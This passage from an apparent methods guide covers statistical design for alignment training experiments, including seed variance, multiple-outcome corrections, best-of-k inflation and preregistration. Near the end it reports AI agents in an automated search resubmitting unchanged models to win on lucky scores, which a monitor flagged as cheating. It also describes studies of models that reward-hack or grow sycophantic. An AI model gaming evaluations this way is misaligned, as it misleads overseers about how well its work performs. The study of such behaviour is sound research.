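In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, using about 820,000 H100-hours. For each of the 300 pairs of recipes, they checked whether the recipe that did better at a small size also did better at 1 billion weights, averaged over ten benchmarks and three seeds. Comparisons at 150 million weights, which need about 2% of the compute used at 1 billion, identified the better recipe in about 80% of pairs, compared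 with 50% for guessing.

Some of the misses may come from noise in the large models, whose standard deviation across seeds was as high as 2 points for some recipes. Others happen because the recipe that is better at a small size is overtaken by another as models grow. Magnusson and colleagues often saw such crossovers, but had trouble distinguishing them from noise. Fitting trends over several sizes could in principle predict a crossover, but none of the eight methods they tried beat ranking the recipes at one size with the same compute.

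Accuracy also depended on the benchmark. Small models predicted an easy science test well with very little compute, but hardly predicted BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, at any size. Programming tests were unpredictable when scored as right or wrong, because small models almost never solve the problems. Scoring the probability of the correct answer instead raised accuracy to about 80%. When small models are too weak to show a behaviour, an alignment study could similarly measure the probability they give to a misaligned answer. None of the benchmarks measured safety, so the 80% figure may not apply to misalignment.

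A small-scale result can also depend on settings unrelated to the intervention. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 125 million weights on a web dataset and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original dataset produced the better model at one learning rate (the size of each training step), but the other version did at a slightly higher rate.

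Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with a single training step. For small steps, the change in loss depends mainly on whether the training data push the model in a useful direction. For larger steps, the curvature of the loss also matters, and it can change which dataset gives the lower loss. They therefore recommend ranking datasets with a very low learning rate. Across 23 recipes, this raised the rank correlation with carefully tuned 1-billion-weight models to above 0.95. The method is well supported for loss, but a model trained this way may learn too little to show the behaviours that alignment researchers study.

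The ranking of post-training methods can also change with model size. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared ways of training models on school mathematics. With 1.5 billion weights, SimPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, scored 38.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions scored 54.4%. With 7 billion weights, SimPO ranked first with 85.8% and ordinary fine-tuning ranked last with 76.4%.

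Li attributes the reversal to size, but the 7-billion-weight models were also the only ones in the main comparison trained with LoRA. To separate the two explanations, Li compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at 3 billion weights and found little difference. Full fine-tuning at 7 billion was too expensive, so the data can't show whether LoRA matters only at the larger size. A software fault had also made runs with different seeds identical. Li fixed it and repeated the smaller runs, but the repeated 7-billion-weight scores still show no variation, so the reversal is in effect based on one run per method. Still, the 9.4-point gap is large compared with 2.0 points, the highest seed SD measured after the fix.

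Other findings hold across model sizes. Chang and colleagues repeated part of their study on models with 150 million and 300 million weights, and again found that which jailbreaks worked depended heavily on the pretraining run.

Small runs are therefore best for choosing which interventions to test, checking whether the outcome's distribution has two peaks, and fixing faults in the procedure, but a claim about large models still needs large runs. A lab with compute for eight large runs might use six to compare two arms of three runs each, and use the rest of the compute for about 50 small runs. With 25 small runs per arm, it could detect an effect of about 0.8 seed SDs in the small models. If the large models then showed the same effect, the two experiments together would be stronger evidence than either alone.

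### Designs for two, six, eight and twenty runs

These designs suit one intervention and one main outcome. The minimum detectable effect is for a two-sided t-test and assumes a seed SD of 3.44 points:

| Runs | Design | Smallest one-sided p-value | Minimum detectable effect | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 against 1 | 0.5 | None | These two models differ, or this training can produce the behaviour |
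| 6 | 3 against 3 | 0.05 | 10.6 points | The intervention has a large effect in the predicted direction |
| 8 | 4 against 4 | 0.014 | 8.2 points | The intervention has a large effect, in whichever direction |
| 20 | 10 against 10 | 0.000005 | 4.6 points | The average effect is about this large, or is smaller than a stated margin |

With a budget of two runs, the lab should use one run per arm, test both models thoroughly, and report how large the standard deviation across seeds would have to be to explain the gap. If suitable baselines already exist, it should use both runs for the intervention. Comparing two new runs with ten exchangeable baselines can give a p-value as low as 1/66, which is enough for a claim about the average effect.

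With six runs, an exact test can support a claim only in a direction the lab chose beforehand. If the intervention's dose can vary, using two runs at each of three doses lowers the smallest possible p-value to 1/90. For a post-training intervention, branching from two or three pretraining checkpoints supports a broader claim than branching from one.

Eight runs, four per arm, allow a two-sided exact test and are enough to notice if the intervention makes training much less consistent. If two interventions are equally important and unlikely to interact, the factorial design can support a claim about each.

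With twenty runs, the lab can estimate the effect's size with a 95% interval of about 3 points either way. If the true effect is zero, the lab also has a good chance of showing that the effect is smaller than 5 points. It could still miss rare failures.

With ten intervention runs, the lab can also write a new set of documents for each run instead of reusing one set. This requires no extra training. The scores will probably vary more, but the result will apply to documents of that kind, not just to one set.

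## Many outcomes, many attempts and plans fixed in advance

Those designs assume one intervention and one main outcome. Most alignment studies score every model on several tests, and many try several versions of a method and report the best one. Each extra test or attempt makes it more likely that something will look like an effect by chance.

### Ten outcomes and eight runs

If an intervention does nothing and a lab tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Ten tests at the 0.5% level have at most a 5% chance (10 × 0.5%) of producing any false positive, whether or not the outcomes are related.

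With few runs, the corrected threshold can be lower than any p-value a permutation test can return. With four runs per arm, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/70 = 0.014, so no outcome could pass 0.005 even if the intervention removed all misbehaviour. Passing 0.005 requires at least five runs per arm for a one-sided test and six for a two-sided test. A two-sided t-test can pass 0.005 with four runs per arm, but the averages would have to differ by 3.1 pooled SDs, compared with 1.7 at 0.05.

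Other approaches also limit the overall false positive rate to 5%, without raising the floor. For ten outcomes and four runs per arm:

| Approach | Lowest one-sided p-value after correction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction | 0.14 | No outcome can be significant |
| One primary outcome | 0.014 | The other nine can only suggest effects |
| Composite score | 0.014 | Doesn't show which outcome changed |
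| Fixed order | 0.014 | Testing ends at the first non-significant outcome |
| Largest-difference permutation test | 0.014 | Needs a larger effect as outcomes are added |

A composite works well when the intervention should improve everything a little. The lab divides each outcome by its SD over all the runs and averages the results. If the chance deviations of any two outcomes have correlation r, the average of k outcomes has a seed SD of

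√((1 + (k − 1)r)/k)

times that of a single outcome. With ten outcomes and r = 0.3, this is 0.61. An effect of one seed SD on all ten outcomes then becomes 1.6 SDs of the composite, but the same effect on only one outcome shrinks to 0.16.

In fixed-order testing, the lab ranks its outcomes beforehand and tests each in turn at the full 5% level, stopping at the first result that isn't significant. The lab can make a false claim only if it gets a significant result on the first outcome in the list that the intervention doesn't affect, which happens at most 5% of the time. This suits a lab with a clear order of priorities, such as harmful compliance first and politeness last.

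The largest-difference permutation test, which Westfall and Young described in 1993, doesn't require the outcomes to be put in order. For every way of relabelling the runs, the lab computes the difference on each outcome and keeps only the largest. It then ranks each observed difference among these maxima. Each run keeps all its outcomes when it is relabelled, so the test accounts for the correlation between them.

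Suppose a data filter gives these percentages, with the second outcome being sycophantic answers, which agree with a user who is wrong:

| Outcome | Filtered runs | Baseline runs | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 12, 15, 17 | 18, 21, 24 | 6.3 |
| Sycophantic answers | 30, 35, 36 | 33, 34, 42 | 2.7 |

The two outcomes vary by similar amounts, so the lab can compare drops in points. None of the other 19 splits gives a drop above 5.7 on either outcome, so the corrected p-value for misaligned answers is 1/20 = 0.05. A Bonferroni correction would have doubled it to 0.10. For sycophantic answers, six of the 20 splits give a drop of at least 2.7 on one outcome or the other, so p = 0.30. With ten outcomes, each wrong split could exceed the observed drop on any of the ten, so only a very clean separation would still give the minimum p-value of 0.05.

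### Twenty-eight comparisons

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* used a Bonferroni correction and included enough runs for results to meet the stricter threshold. Consistency training teaches a model to respond similarly to related prompts or across repeated samples. The researchers fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways, applied seven versions of consistency training, and counted how often the misbehaviour fell. They tested each of the 28 combinations of misbehaviour and training version against an even split between rises and falls, with a significance threshold of 0.05/28, or about 0.0018.

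A two-sided sign test needs at least 11 runs to get below the threshold, because 10 runs that all agree give a p-value of 2/2¹⁰ = 0.00195, just above it. The study had 20 to 27 runs per combination, and six combinations passed. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, fell in all 20 runs of one method, while sycophancy fell in only 4 of 27 runs of another.

The runs are not fully independent, though. Most of them come from four or five base models with five seeds each, and seeds on one base model tend to respond alike. Averaged over five of the methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B but fell by 0.2 points in the version of that model already trained to follow instructions. If runs on the same base model have correlation ρ, then n runs in groups of five are worth roughly

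n/(1 + 4ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of 0.25 reduces 20 runs to ten, one fewer than the test needs.

The sign tests are still reasonable evidence about these base models. For a claim about language models in general, each base model counts as one observation, and no combination had more than seven, so the two-sided p-value can't be below 0.016. The pooled tests overcount further. Sycophancy fell in 43 of 174 runs, and the paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹, but those runs started from only 27 fine-tuned models, each counted up to seven times.

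An even split is also a poor substitute for a baseline arm. The researchers later fine-tuned 20 misbehaving models of each kind on their own plain outputs, without any consistency step. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, so further training explains much of the improvement. Average sycophancy hardly changed in these controls but rose by 4 to 8 points under four of the five comparable methods. This supports the paper's claim that consistency training itself increases sycophancy, though only one of those methods differed significantly from the control (p = 0.042, before any correction).

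### The best of k runs

Picking the best of several runs inflates its score even if all of them used the same recipe. For k normally distributed runs with seed SD σ, the best one exceeds the true average by an expected

σ × k × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

where φ is the normal curve and Φ(x) is the share of it below x. For two runs this simplifies to σ/√π.

| Identical runs | Expected lead of the best, in seed SDs | In points, if σ = 3.44 |
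|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.4 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 9.1 |

The same thing happens when a lab tries k different methods that are equally good. If the methods' true averages differ, part of the winner's lead is real. When those averages are normally distributed with SD τ, the expected real share is τ²/(τ² + σ²), or half when τ = σ. The lab can avoid guessing τ by retraining the winner with new seeds and reporting only those runs.

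### Automated searches for training methods

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes selection on a much larger scale. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The agents proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, saw its score on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. They tried 44 to 221 methods per failure. The winning methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

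The score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. It was zero if any benchmark failed to improve, so a method couldn't win by doing well on only one. In one restricted search on sycophancy, the winning method closed 41% of the gap on one benchmark but only 1.5% on another, and its overall score was 6%.

Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark per failure from the agents. The method that led the search beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. Hidden benchmarks are a good check against methods that exploit quirks of the visible tests, and against luck in the choice of questions. But if the lab tests the winning model without retraining it, a hidden benchmark doesn't remove the luck of the training run. A seed that happens to make a model more honest on the visible tests will probably make it more honest on the hidden one too.

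Suppose 150 methods are equally good, the seed SD is 3.44 points on both kinds of test, and a run's luck on one has a correlation of 0.5 with its luck on the other. The winner's hidden score would then overstate its method's average by

0.5 × 2.65 × 3.44 = 4.6 points

The score would be accurate for that model, but another lab that used the method would on average get a model 4.6 points worse.

Most of the gains on the visible benchmarks are too large for a lucky seed to explain. Chen and colleagues also applied the selected methods to larger models, which required new training runs, and the hidden-benchmark gains persisted for all ten failures. If the methods were as likely to hurt as to help, all ten would improve only about one time in 1,000. So the search probably tends to find methods that work, but with only one new run per method, the size of each effect remains uncertain.

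The order of the best methods is even less certain. Chen and colleagues put four of the deception methods through a separate audit, in which another AI tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. The top-ranked method scored 5.7 and one from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, where lower is safer, and their intervals overlapped. The ranking in the top half may have been mostly noise, or further gains on the benchmarks may not have carried over to the audit, but Chen and colleagues note that four methods are too few to tell.

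Some agents exploited noise deliberately. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of them an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in case it scored higher the second time. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these resubmissions reached the top three of its ranking by luck.

Testing many outcomes separately can also hide a consistent harm. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, but with 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to be significant. Scores on the instruction-following test fell for all ten winners, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them, and all ten passed. A two-sided sign test on ten falls out of ten gives a p-value of 0.002. That value is too low because the ten results share the same 200 questions and some of the same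 base models, but together the results suggest a harm that no single test detected.

### Tuning both arms equally

The study also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who spent up to eight hours on each of 30 ideas. Chen and colleagues trained each idea with three seeds, but the researchers couldn't see the results and revise their ideas. For all seven failures the humans worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150, so the agents had more chances both to improve their methods and to get lucky. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both advantages and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

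A fairer comparison used 30 new searches that started from the human ideas and 30 that started without them, with the same tuning allowed in both groups. The two groups performed about equally well. Each search counts as one observation, so picking the best method from each search benefits both groups equally.

Settings not usually considered part of a method can matter as much as the method. Vaidya and colleagues gave their new optimiser and a rival, NorMuon, equal learning-rate tuning, and the new optimiser finished 0.011 nats behind in a longer test. But weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step, was at least six times as strong for NorMuon at its chosen learning rate. When they gave the new optimiser the same decay and retuned its learning rate, it finished 0.005 nats ahead. Doubling the decay then improved both optimisers by more than the gap between them.

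Using new seeds for the final comparison matters even when tuning is modest. If a lab tries three equally good learning rates on two seeds each and reports the highest average, that average will be too high by an expected 0.6 seed SDs (0.85/√2). Tuning both arms equally cancels this bias only if they are equally noisy, whereas new seeds remove it from each arm.

### Runs that fail

A lab can safely repeat a run that a power cut or faulty chip interrupted, because the failure had nothing to do with the training method. But if a run diverges, meaning that its loss shoots up and never recovers, the intervention may have made training unstable, and dropping the run would hide that effect.

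Suppose a lab trains four runs per arm, one intervention run diverges, and the other three beat every baseline. Without the failed run, a one-sided exact test gives p = 1/35 = 0.029. If the lab ranks the failed run last and uses a rank test, p = 12/70 = 0.17. Ranking failures last is the safer rule when a failed run is a bad result in practice. If the lab would restart a failed run with a new seed in practice, it can do the same in the experiment, provided it applies the same rule to both arms and reports how many runs it replaced.

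Missing runs can determine whether a result is significant. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, 15 of the 125 planned runs on emergent misalignment with smaller models are missing, all from three of the five methods. The paper excluded models in which the initial fine-tuning failed, but this doesn't explain the missing runs, because the methods shared their starting models and an exclusion would have affected all five. Under one method, six runs are missing and misalignment fell in 16 of the other 21 (p = 0.027). The p-value would be 0.44 if misalignment had risen in all six missing runs, and 0.0015, low enough to pass the corrected threshold, if it had fallen in all six.

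### What to fix before the first run

Preregistration means recording a plan, with a date, before collecting the results. For a training study, the plan should state:

- the claim, the unit of replication, and the smallest effect that would matter
- the primary outcome, including the prompts, the judge, any cut-off score, and the stage of training at which to measure it
- the number of runs per arm, their seeds and hardware, and the rule for stopping or adding runs, since stopping at the first significant result inflates false positives
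- the statistical test, its direction, and the smallest p-value it can return after any correction, a check that would have caught Asjad's unreachable criterion
- how much tuning each arm gets, and on which seeds
- which runs count as failed and what happens to them
- how the lab will choose a winner among several methods, and how many new runs it will then train

The cut-off belongs in the plan because it can change the size of the effect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* counts an answer as misaligned if a judge scores it below 30 out of 100. When the researchers rescored 75 of their runs with cut-offs from 20 to 40, misalignment fell in at least 96% of the runs at every cut-off, but the average fall grew from 1.6 to 6.7 points.

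Chen and colleagues' agents had to describe each method before training it and couldn't change the description afterwards. This prevents an agent from inventing a rationale once it knows the score, but the winner is still the best of many methods, so researchers also need a plan for choosing among them.

Zhang separated choosing a change from testing it in a study of how an AI agent can recover from failed household tasks. A score for each step determined which action to change, one set of simulated attempts determined the replacement, and a fresh set measured whether it helped. With two of the scores tested, success was 8.5 points higher than when the agent restarted from the same point and repeated the original action. The interval, adjusted for seven comparisons, was 0.6 to 20.6 points.

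Zhang also set a condition in advance for repeating a small training experiment. The two arms had to differ by at least 5 points after six updates, in the same direction as after three. The difference was +1.6 points after three updates and −1.6 after six, so Zhang did not scale up the experiment. The rule was sensible for deciding where to use compute, but it would be too lenient as a test of the method. Judging by the published interval, variation between test tasks alone would produce a 5-point difference about a quarter of the time.

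The most useful thing to publish afterwards is a table with one row per run, giving its arm, seed, hardware, date and score on every outcome. It should include tuning runs, failed runs and abandoned methods. Readers can then apply a different correction, check for clusters, or reuse the baselines. The table would also clear up simple discrepancies. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* reports 602 runs in its text, but its results tables add up to 682, apparently because the text gives 80 runs for two methods together and the tables give 80 for each. Departures from the plan are often justified, but the lab should also list them all so that readers can judge them.

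### Exploring without a plan

To write a plan, researchers must know what to measure, and with a new kind of model or training, nobody may know yet. Much exploratory work is reading outputs, following up oddities and changing the experiment halfway. A strict plan would slow this down or lead researchers to ignore whatever they hadn't predicted. When a run costs a few dollars, trying an idea and repeating it if it looks promising is often quicker than writing a plan.

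*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* reports a result of this kind in its largest models. Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking in the smaller models, but in models with 70 billion weights reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points. The ten runs are five methods applied to just two starting models, so the result is far less certain than the p = 0.002 that a sign test on ten runs would give. The researchers rightly call it exploratory. If it is real, safety results from small models could be misleading for large ones, so it deserves a follow-up with a plan fixed in advance, several new starting models and reward hacking as the only primary outcome.

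Exploration becomes a problem when a paper presents exploratory results as if the researchers had planned the tests in advance. A lab can use cheap runs to find an effect and choose an outcome, then write down a plan and use its expensive runs to test that one effect with new seeds. If it can't afford the expensive runs, it can still publish the exploratory results, along with the number of methods and outcomes it tried.
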